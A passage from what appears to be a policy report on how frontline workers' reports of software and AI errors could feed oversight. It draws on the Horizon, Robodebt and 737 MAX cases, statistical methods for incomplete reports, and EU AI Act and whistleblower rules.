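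The commission also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the scheme for approval in 2015. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Campbell, of corrupt conduct. This is consistent with the findings that she breached the code of conduct, because corruption is a different and more serious charge.

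An outside body that relies on the organisation for documents can make things worse, because its approval gives managers a reason to dismiss the next complaint. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies and their staff have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain information. It also recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes, a process for managers to review and answer their feedback, and time in frontline jobs for senior officials. These measures would make it harder for managers to say they had not heard staff concerns, but Taylor's email had already reached the top of the department.

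### Pilots' reports on the Boeing 737 MAX

American pilots had a reporting channel without these obvious defects, because NASA receives their reports and removes their names. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX look like a test of that channel. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

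After the second crash, journalists searched the public database of NASA's reporting system and found that American pilots had filed several reports about the MAX in the months between. Some coverage treated these as warnings that the authorities had missed. Most of them, however, concerned other systems:

| What the pilot reported | System | Connection with the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The nose dropped just after the crew switched on the autopilot (two flights) | Autopilot | Probably none, since MCAS operated only with the autopilot off |
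| The engines did not go to the commanded thrust | Autothrottle | None known |
| The flight manual did not describe MCAS | Documentation and training | Direct, but the pilot wrote after the Lion Air crash had drawn attention to MCAS |

None of these reports described MCAS activating by mistake, so the regulator learned little new about the fault from them. It already had stronger evidence from the first crash. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to tell crews how to respond if the nose kept dropping. The next month its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't corrected. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a correction, assuming that crews who knew the procedure would cope in the meantime.

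The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. The nose repeatedly moved down until they switched off the electric trim that moves the tail, and they landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned disagreements between instruments but left out the nose-down movements and the switches they had used. Indonesian investigators found that the mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked that information. Protecting the pilots from punishment might not have changed the entry, because someone would have had to ask them what else had happened.

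### Comparing the receivers

The table compares the recipients of reports in these cases, and also includes those who handled complaints about the TCAS collision-avoidance software in the early 1990s. The entries are simplified, particularly where people within an organisation disagreed.

| Receiver | Independence | Cost of admitting a fault | Presumption about who was at fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
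| Post Office, on disputed shortfalls | None, it was also owed the money | Repayments, failed prosecutions and lost trust in Horizon | The subpostmaster | It defended Horizon until the 2019 judgment |
| Fujitsu, on the wrong opening balances | None, it maintained the software | A code fix and corrections for 14 branches | Open once engineers investigated | Cause found in three days, fix in eight months |
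| Robodebt's managers | None | The planned savings and the scheme's legality | The welfare recipient | The scheme ran until November 2019 |
| Ombudsman, on Robodebt | Formally independent, but reliant on officials for evidence | Little for the Ombudsman, a great deal for the departments | No clear presumption | It found the scheme lawful |
| NASA and the FAA, on the 737 MAX | NASA independent, but the FAA had certified the aircraft | Grounding a new fleet | The software, though the FAA expected crews to cope | Interim instructions until the second crash |
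| FAA and industry, on TCAS | Mixed, with pilots and airlines taking part | A software revision | Disputed between pilots and controllers | Two revised versions |

An organisation's independence explains less of this than advocates of a reporting programme might expect. Fujitsu corrected several bugs quickly although it was not independent, and the independent Ombudsman reached the wrong conclusion. Independence probably still helps people to come forward. A body that collected reports from many branches could also have noticed that callers who each believed they were alone had the same problem, but it would have needed Fujitsu's logs to establish the cause.

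How much an organisation stood to lose by admitting a fault fits the outcomes better. The comparison within Horizon is the most informative, because the companies, the software and the period were largely the same. The companies could correct a bug in weeks or months when that meant changing some code and adjusting a few accounts, but they resisted a general admission that would have cast doubt on debts and convictions. There are other possible explanations, since one reproducible bug is also easier to diagnose than the cause of an old shortfall. Six cases, most of them famous failures, are too few to rank the factors with any confidence.

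Presuming that the person rather than the software is at fault can be reasonable at first, when most discrepancies are user errors, such as clerks entering a pouch twice. The presumption becomes dangerous when the person accused has to disprove it. Subpostmasters had to explain a shortfall without seeing the error logs, and welfare recipients had to find old payslips to challenge a figure based on their average income. In both cases the organisation could treat missing evidence as confirmation that the software was right, so its figures on repaid debts made the system look more accurate than it was.

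Whether more reports would help therefore depends on whether the organisation lacks information or the willingness to act on it. More calls to Fujitsu's specialists about duplicated cash deliveries would probably have exposed the Dalmellington bug years earlier, because nobody there knew about it and nobody had much to lose by finding it. More emails from Robodebt's compliance officers would have repeated what government officials had written in 2014. The department stopped using income averaging as the sole basis for debts only after people challenged the method in court and the government's own lawyers advised the government that it could not defend it.

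## What can be inferred from incomplete reports?

Even an organisation that wants to find its faults hears about only some of them, and the people who report a fault are not typical of everyone who encountered it. Sceptics regard such reports as noise. Advocates reply that a few reports can reveal a fault even if they can't show how common it is. Who is right depends largely on what an analyst wants to learn.

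### Why a count of reports is not an error rate

If no reports are mistaken, the expected number of reports is the number of outputs, times the share that are wrong, times the chance that a worker reports a wrong output. An analyst who knows only the number of reports and outputs cannot determine the error rate or the reporting rate. If a scheduling tool assigns 10,000 shifts and nurses send ten reports, the tool may have made 100 errors and nurses reported one in ten, or it may have made 1,000 errors and they reported one in a hundred.

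The FAA advises against using reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to determine distributions or trends, because the chance that an incident is reported is unknown and varies from group to group. It still considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards that deserve further analysis.

Trends in the number of reports are especially easy to misread. NASA ASRS recorded 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, but this does not mean that flying became 39 per cent safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. Publicity can also affect how much people report. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped to predict later voluntary reporting. A surge of reports about a sepsis alert after a well-publicised death might therefore mean that nurses are paying more attention, not that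 the alert has got worse.

Incomplete reports can establish the minimum number of times an event happened. doc.surf's *aviation safety reporting system* quotes NASA's staff, who point out that people reported 34,404 altitude overshoots between 1988 and 1994, so at least that many must have happened. This holds only if the reports are accurate and no event was counted twice, but a minimum is often enough to justify an investigation.

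To estimate a rate, researchers need a sample chosen by a known random procedure, but random selection does not help much if people misremember events or misunderstand the question. NASA tried random sampling in a large survey of pilots. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the survey team consulted ASRS analysts when choosing the questions, so voluntary reports influenced what it measured. But the answers were unreliable. Asked how often they had landed while another aircraft was on or crossing the runway, 240 pilots reported 928 such events. About 20 of those pilots accounted for more than half, and one reported 100. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports the Academies' conclusion that nobody should use the data to measure rates or trends.

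### How many occurrences it takes to produce a report

Finding out that a fault exists is much easier than measuring how common it is, because one good report may be enough. Suppose a worker who encounters a fault notices it 30 per cent of the time, blames the system in half of those cases, and then reports it 7 per cent of the time. The 7 per cent is the share of problems whose cause nurses raised with anyone in Tucker and Edmondson's study. The other two figures are invented. The probability that one occurrence leads to a report is then 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.07 = 0.0105, or about 1 per cent.

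If each occurrence independently has a 0.0105 chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report from n occurrences is 1 − (1 − 0.0105)ⁿ. This chance is 41 per cent for fifty occurrences and almost 100 per cent for a thousand. An analyst who wants a second report before acting has to wait longer, since the chance of two or more reports from fifty occurrences is only about 10 per cent.

The same formula shows that an absence of reports proves little. Even after 284 occurrences, there would be a 5 per cent chance that nobody had reported any of them.

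The calculation fails when all the workers face the same obstacle. Suppose that in 7 per cent of hospitals everyone reports the faults they recognise, and in the other 93 per cent nobody dares to. The average chance of a report per occurrence is still 0.0105. But if all thousand occurrences are in one hospital, the chance of hearing about the fault is only 7 per cent, because either all the staff there report the faults they recognise or none do. More occurrences there would not raise that chance. They also would not help if the fault were invisible to everyone, like the sepsis model's misstated risks.

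Collecting reports from many workplaces recovers some of what is lost. If the thousand occurrences are spread evenly over 20 such hospitals, the chance that at least one hospital has staff who report is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77 per cent. This is a good argument for a programme that covers every organisation using a product, provided the hospitals' reporting cultures are independent. Twenty hospitals in one chain, with the same managers and fear of dismissal, may behave more like a single hospital.

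### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug-safety researchers have long had to work with voluntary reports. They rarely know how many patients had a side effect, so they ask whether it makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same method can compare a new version of a software product with the other versions in use:

| | Reports that name the fault | Reports of anything else | Total |
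|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 24 | b = 96 | 120 |
| Other versions | c = 30 | d = 570 | 600 |

The proportional reporting ratio is (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)). The fault accounts for 24 of 120 reports about the new version (20 per cent) and 30 of 600 about the others (5 per cent), so the ratio is 4. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the reports are independent.

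An advantage of the ratio is that it doesn't depend on how readily users report problems in general. If users of the new version report every kind of problem twice as often, a and b both double and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio will change if something affects reports of this fault more than reports of others. The provider may have warned users of the new version to look out for the fault, or added a button for reporting it. The hospitals that upgraded first may also treat sicker patients, whose cases expose a weakness that every version has.

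The ratio can also rise because the new version fixed other problems. If that version eliminated about four-fifths of the other complaints, the fault would make up about 20 per cent of those that remained, even if it was no more common than before. If every version has the fault equally, the ratio will be close to 1, however much harm the fault does. An analyst should therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to inspect the new version, for instance by running the same cases through both versions, but a low ratio does not show that the fault is absent or harmless.

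### Testing whether one group suffers more

A caseworker who sees a few doubtful refusals cannot tell whether the system is harder on one group of claimants. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose testing for this as reports arrive, by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system.

Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of applicants but 17.5 per cent of reports, and is therefore over-represented by a factor of 1.75. The group may suffer more harm or report harm more readily. If it files at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per harmful event, its risk of harm must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. In general, over-representation by a factor of β implies a relative risk of at least β/b, where b is the highest plausible ratio of the group's reporting rate to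 the average.

An analyst who ran an ordinary significance test after every report would have many chances to raise a false alarm. One of Dai and colleagues' methods avoids this by treating the evidence as an imaginary bet. To test whether the group's share of reports exceeds 17.5 per cent, the analyst starts with a stake of 1. With the largest bet they allow, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.825, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825. If the true share is 17.5 per cent, the stake does not grow on average (0.175 × 1.825 + 0.825 × 0.825 = 1), and if the share is lower, the stake tends to shrink. A very large stake is therefore strong evidence that the share is higher. With 29 groups and a 10 per cent limit on the chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group once its stake reaches 29 ÷ 0.10 = 290. The full method adjusts the size of the bet as reports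 come in.

Dai and colleagues ran the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set to 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later research confirmed that young men were at higher risk. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021, someone would first have had to notice it in individual patients. The researchers also had to estimate how many people of each age and sex had been vaccinated, by multiplying the share in each age group by the share of each sex.

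Their second test used records of American mortgage applications, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The researchers counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No applicant had filed a report, so they simulated several reporting patterns. With β at 1.2, the betting method needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, and the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.65 to 1.70. With β at 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports, more than most deployers could hope to receive.

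The simulation also showed that the test can flag groups that have suffered hardly any extra harm. In one run with β at 1.6, the researchers used a quicker version of the test and assumed that applicants in worse financial health were more likely to report. The test correctly found groups that were over-represented among reports, but the first group flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Nobody can check the assumption about b from the reports alone.

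Reports from frontline workers would fit the test's assumptions even less well. The basic version of the test treats each report as an independent draw, but one conscientious caseworker may file dozens. If that caseworker's office mainly serves one ethnic group, the group will be over-represented in the reports even if the system treats everyone alike. An analyst could reduce this problem by comparing claimants within the same office, though each comparison would then have fewer reports.

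### Overrides as unwritten reports

When a worker overrides an output, the override leaves a record even if the worker doesn't file a report. Overrides are far more common than reports, and they can be informative even when workers have not diagnosed a problem, as when Allegheny screeners investigated many families the tool had scored too low.

People override outputs for many reasons. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined six months of overrides at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group with about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode eight of the eleven, which had a stable pattern, about 95 per cent of the time. They also overrode the remaining alerts about 75 per cent of the time, so a high rate alone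 hardly distinguishes a faulty alert from an ordinary one. An expert panel traced four of the eight to regulatory requirements, which the hospital could not simply drop.

A sudden change in overrides is more useful because it can show where to look for a problem. In April 2023, overrides of an alert about patients' infection precautions rose sharply, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews revealed that the hospital group had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and that bedside nurses, many of them new, thought infection-control staff should handle the alert. The team recommended sending it only to them.

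Other studies show that workers can have mixed reasons for overrides. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which postpones a decision rather than rejecting the advice. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of automated drug cabinets, found that nurses sometimes override the cabinet's checks because of queues or confusion about the rules.

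Comments can help to separate these reasons. *Cranky comments* analysed what clinicians at Partners HealthCare, another American hospital group, typed when they overrode alerts. A simple word-based classifier ranked the alert rules by how likely they were to be faulty, and 17 of its top 20 were faulty. According to Extract Systems' *identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, 62 of the 120 rules in the study were broken and another 13 needed improvement, so a random 20 would have contained about 10 to 13 faulty rules. Searching for words that expressed irritation also worked well, but ranking the rules by their number of comments did worse than a random order.

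Learning from incomplete reports depends on people writing something meaningful. At two Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 37.7 per cent of overridden medication alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. They typed a comment for fewer than one in 200, and 68 per cent of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC". Requiring a comment every time would probably produce more nonsense.

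Override logs also cannot show that an alert failed to appear, because there was nothing to override. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that such failures are particularly hard to detect. A nurse who knows when a warning usually appears may still notice its absence, but would have to write a report to tell anyone.

Ordinary reports from users have a good record of exposing faults. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes 68 alert malfunctions that the Partners researchers collected from American health-care institutions. Users' reports to help desks and similar channels had exposed more of them than any other method. Five had been found by chance, when a student read the override comments. The sample contains only malfunctions that somebody eventually found, so it can't show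 what share of all faults users would catch. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from cloud services for generative AI, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents, though those people were not necessarily frontline workers.

### Duplicates, campaigns and the cost of reading

Ten messages about a locked gate may come from ten drivers, from one annoyed driver, or from ten drivers who read the same forum post. Suppose that 19 of the 24 reports of the fault in the new software version were copies of one message. Counting those 19 as one report leaves 6 reports of the fault among 102 reports about that version, and the proportional reporting ratio falls from 4 to about 1.2.

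Deleting every similar report would be a mistake, however. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) examined American vehicle-recall filings and found that 39 per cent of the descriptions of a defect's consequences exactly matched the text of another recall, because manufacturers reuse standard wording. A union might likewise give its members a template for reporting missing hours, and each completed form could describe a different mistake. Analysts need to count messages, people and occurrences separately. A campaign in which each person attaches a different payslip is strong evidence, unlike one in which everyone repeats the same rumour.

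Software can help match reports to known incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports, drawn largely from news coverage, about 815 known AI incidents. Its language models turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then rank the known incidents by similarity to a new report. Using the full description as well as the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. A person still has to decide whether the best match is the same incident, and a new fault that resembles an old one could easily be filed under the wrong incident.

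Screening reports takes a lot of staff time. ASRS received about 408 reports per working day in 2023, and two analysts screen each one. If each analyst spent five minutes on a report, screening would take 68 hours a day, enough work for about nine full-time analysts. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that overly broad duties to report AI problems could overwhelm a programme with poor data. They would at first make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser ones to voluntary reports. This would limit the workload, but most early signs of a fault would then have to come from voluntary reports.

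### Sorting reports by machine

Ihshaish and colleagues tested how well software can sort ASRS reports into those that are mainly about the aircraft and those that are not. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of selected reports that belong in a category with the share of the category that the software finds. A perfect score is 1. A language model scored about 0.875 on the reporters' own accounts and 0.89 on analysts' summaries. That would be good enough to help order a queue, but the test contained equal numbers of both kinds of report. If only one report in twenty were urgent and the software made mistakes at a similar rate, most of the reports it marked as urgent would not be urgent.

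The same study shows that the quality of a prediction depends heavily on what the sender of the report knew. At GE Aerospace, software predicted which part of a faulty cockpit display technicians would replace. It scored 0.78 when it read the technicians' diagnosis, but only 0.33 when it read the customer's original complaint. None of the model changes tested made a difference of more than 0.09. Current language models are much more capable than those tested and would probably get more out of a complaint, but they cannot recover facts that nobody had established when the customer wrote it. A worker's first report of a system error will often be like the customer's complaint, so a follow-up call, or a button that attaches the system's inputs, may help more than better software for sorting reports.

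Some apparent sorting errors were not the software's fault. GE engineers reviewed 168 apparent errors and judged that in 126 of them the technician's report conflicted with the record of which parts had been replaced. The engineers could see the software's answers, which may have influenced their judgments.

Letting software decide which reports people read first is safer than letting it decide which reports they never read. Analysts can then check a random sample from the bottom of the queue to find out what the software is missing. If they read 300 of 10,000 low-ranked reports and find nothing important, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of those low-ranked reports matter, though that could still mean nearly 100 important reports that nobody has read.

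## How worker reports could enter AI oversight

Frontline workers have few channels for reporting a suspected system error, which limits the reports analysts can sort and count. Most existing channels serve a related purpose, such as telling regulators about serious harm or protecting people who expose lawbreaking. How useful they are to a nurse or driver depends on whether the worker can use them, what protection they offer, whether anyone replies, and whether the recipient can get the system changed.

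### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that evaluates workers' performance, assigns them tasks based on their behaviour or assesses claims for public benefits. *Article 3* defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Software that only follows rules written by people probably falls outside this definition, so the Act would probably not have helped subpostmasters who reported faults in Horizon.

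The European Commission's text of *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Before employers use a high-risk system at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

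A deployer that hears of a dangerous fault would therefore have to do more than correct the one case. But the article does not require deployers to ask workers what they have seen. A hospital could assign oversight to two people in its IT department, and the nurses would only have a right to know that the system was in use. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. The Horizon bug that duplicated cash transfers at Dalmellington went undiagnosed for almost six years, and engineers could trace its history only because the old records still existed.

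Workers may be able to negotiate more than the AI Act gives them. According to the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92*, the Act leaves employers' existing duties to consult workers intact. Article 2(11), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows national laws and collective agreements that favour workers more than the Act does. A union could use a collective agreement to secure a reporting channel.

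None of the deployer duties applies yet. An amending law of 8 July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the high-risk rules will start to apply to uses such as employment and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already in service on those dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. A private hospital could therefore run an unchanged sepsis alert for years without these duties.

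### Serious incidents and near misses

Providers have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* gives them up to 15 days after they or the deployer become aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what caused the incident.

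Most of these reports will go to national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The deployer must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident. Under draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the deployer takes over the reporting if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours.

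The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of this duty. But an incident counts as serious only if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An error that a nurse catches in time normally leads to none of these. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. If errors by AI systems were similar, a duty limited to serious physical harm would cover fewer than one in a hundred. The clause on fundamental rights is broader and could cover a benefits system that discriminates without injuring anyone.

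Near misses fit better under post-market monitoring, which the Act defines as the provider's activities to collect and review experience of a system in use. A provider could include workers' reports, but the definition does not mention them. For the most capable general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists near-miss data among the patterns that a provider should include when they seem connected to a serious incident.

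The starting date of the reporting duty is less clear than that of the deployer duties. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the chapter on incidents was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so the duty may have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Protection for reporting a breach

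Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the provision that extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive forbids retaliation and requires organisations with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. In principle, a worker who uses this channel is better protected, and more certain of an answer, than one who calls a help desk.

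The directive protects reports of unlawful conduct, and a system error may not be unlawful. If benefits software ignores childcare costs, that is a system error, but few caseworkers who report it could say whether it also breaches the AI Act. The directive protects people who reasonably but mistakenly believe they are reporting a breach, but it may not protect someone who merely thinks the software has a bug. The protection has covered the Act since 2 August 2026, although most of the duties that a deployer might breach start later.

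The AI Office has its own whistleblower tool, which lets people get updates and answer further questions while remaining anonymous, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the tool covers providers of general-purpose models, systems that the AI Office supervises directly, and suspected breaches of several of the Act's obligations. A separate tool takes complaints from anyone, but not anonymously, and neither tool is designed for requests such as a driver asking for a map pin to be moved.

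### Platform workers' right to a review

Delivery couriers and ride-hailing drivers have stronger rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Its rules on algorithmic management cover self-employed people as well as employees. A platform must explain automated decisions that affect workers. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may include changing the system or no longer using it.

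This last requirement is unusual because it connects one person's complaint to the system that caused it. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The people who oversee these systems must have the authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so.

The right covers decisions about the worker, such as a blocked account or a withheld payment. A courier could use it if the app penalises them for leaving a bad route, but not if they quietly find another entrance, because then there is no decision to challenge. The review procedure therefore does not cover near misses. It also excludes nurses, caseworkers and most warehouse staff, because they do not work for digital platforms.

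### The position in the United States and Britain

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's rules also require companies to give users a way to report problems. In the United States, California has since required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but the law does not cover a hospital's scheduling tool. American workers therefore depend mainly on rules for their own industry. Manufacturers of medical devices, for example, must report certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that these mandatory reports make up 90 per cent of the agency's central database. Health workers can also report to the agency voluntarily.

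Pannini and Benassi, who call for stricter rules on human oversight, note that Britain has no law specifically on AI. Its general whistleblowing law protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including risks to health and safety. Like the EU directive, it is better suited to reports of dangerous faults than of minor ones.

An opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, argues that public bodies should log AI near misses as they do narrowly avoided workplace accidents. Its main example is a 2026 extradition case in which submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service cited two non-existent legal authorities. The prosecutors said generative AI may have been the source, but blamed inadequate checking. Someone identified the false authorities before the main hearing, and the service reviewed 78 other cases the same lawyer had handled. The piece calls this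 response proportionate but points out that it could show only whether that lawyer had repeated the mistake. Other staff using the same workflow might make it too.

### ECRI's network and hospitals' own schemes

American hospitals have the most developed channels for frontline reports about AI. Since 1972, ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices. In August 2026 it added a route for suspected AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. Clinicians can report without going through their hospital. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators.

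ECRI's network therefore does well on access and replies. It can keep a nurse's name confidential, but this would not stop a hospital from disciplining a nurse it identified some other way. ECRI also cannot order a manufacturer to correct a product, and would usually need the hospital's help to examine its logs. ECRI's announcement does not give the number of AI reports, so it is too early to tell whether clinicians use the new route.

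Staff at the hospital groups MedStar and Duke flag AI problems in the incident-reporting systems they already use, so they don't have to learn a new one. According to Healthcare Innovation, Duke's clinical reviewers work out the cause with the people responsible for the tool, but then reach their own conclusion. This lets the reviewers draw on the knowledge of those who know the software best without giving them the final say on whether a fault exists.

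MedStar is developing recurring tests of its AI tools to use alongside worker reports, because the tests could find errors that doctors overlook. Ratwani, its human factors director, cites simulations in which 75 per cent of doctors missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. Reports could also supply new test cases. If a nurse finds that a drafted note omits a patient's allergy, the hospital could check every later version of the tool for the same error.

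### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim set out seven choices that designers of incident-reporting systems must make. They developed the framework for general-purpose AI and compared systems from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. The last column below contains this report's own suggestions for applying the framework to frontline workers.

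| Choice | Main options | A possible choice for frontline reports |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with a separate route for breaches of the law |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Workers report, and an independent body receives a copy |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights, so that wrongful refusals count |
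| Stage of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All four |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for workers, mandatory for companies after serious harm |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that analysts can ask questions |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts to all deployers, with an audit if a fault persists |

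The fourth choice distinguishes a flaw from its effects. A wrong map pin is a hazard even before anyone orders to that address, and it creates a situation once the app assigns a delivery there. Accepting reports at every stage lets a driver report the pin before anyone loses time over it. But Wei and Heim warn that reports of flaws can overwhelm a system, especially if many are really complaints about the product.

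Their cases also suggest putting the report button on the screen workers already use. In a European survey, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent. Workers may behave differently from shoppers, but a button on that screen will probably attract more reports than a regulator's website. Someone else can then forward the reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this with calls about spills, railway accidents and other incidents, passing them to the right agency.

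Confidentiality is hard to achieve. Wei and Heim cite research showing that people fear identification even when a system is anonymous. In another survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if lawyers could not obtain the reports in court. Survey answers may not match behaviour, and blocking all access could deprive an injured patient of evidence. A compromise would protect the worker's account but leave the logs available to courts.

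Voluntary schemes also need employers to join. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part in C3RS, the railway counterpart of ASRS, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to general-purpose AI, because harms cross many industries and AI developers have almost no unions. These doubts apply less to a programme for hospital nurses, who work in one industry and often have a union. Developers' reluctance to share information about their models would still be a problem.

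### Who should receive the report

The table compares five possible receivers. It describes typical arrangements, and a contract or national law could change several of the entries.

| Receiver | Access for workers | Protection | Reply | Power to change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Usually the easiest to reach | Weak if the report reveals a workaround | Quick if a named person is responsible | Can suspend the system, but often cannot edit its code |
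| Provider | Often only through the employer | Has no direct control over the worker's job, but may reveal the name to the employer | Usually goes to the employer | Can correct the software for every customer |
| Regulator | Open mainly to reports of harm or illegality | Legal remedies against retaliation | Varies with the channel and country | Can order changes, but may ignore minor faults |
| Independent body | Available in few industries | Can withhold names, but cannot prevent dismissal | Can promise one, as ECRI does | Can alert others and publish findings |
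| Union | Mainly for members | Can defend the worker and bargain for immunity | A representative can reply in person | Can press the employer, but usually has no access to logs |

No single receiver of worker reports does well on every criterion. The employer and the provider have the most direct power to correct a system, but workers have most reason to be wary of the employer and may have no way to reach the provider. An independent body is safer to report to, but its advice is easy to ignore. A union can make that advice harder to ignore, if the workplace has one.

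A sensible arrangement would therefore combine them. The worker would send one report to the independent body, which would remove the worker's name and forward the rest to the employer and provider at the same time. Sending it to both would avoid a repeat of one Horizon case, in which Post Office accountants wrote off the discrepancy caused by a bug without asking the engineers to investigate. The union would see the number of reports and the replies, but not the names of claimants or patients. The regulator would receive serious cases and any that the employer and provider had not answered by a deadline.

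Urgent faults need an exception. If a nurse sees that a pump is about to give ten times the right dose, the nurse must first call someone on the ward who can stop it. The confidential report can follow, as it does for pilots.

### A missing field, from the screen to the fix

In a hypothetical example, fourteen councils use the same software to assess housing benefit claims. A caseworker at one council opens a refusal and notices that the claimant's form gives childcare costs of £420 a month, which should reduce the income that counts against the claim. The childcare field in the software's list of inputs is blank. The caseworker corrects the decision under the council's rules and presses a button marked "report a problem".

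The form fills in most of its own fields:

| What the form captures | Who supplies it | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|---|
| Case reference | The software | To find the original record |
| Output, date and time | The software | To see what the caseworker saw |
| Software version | The software | To link the fault to a particular release |
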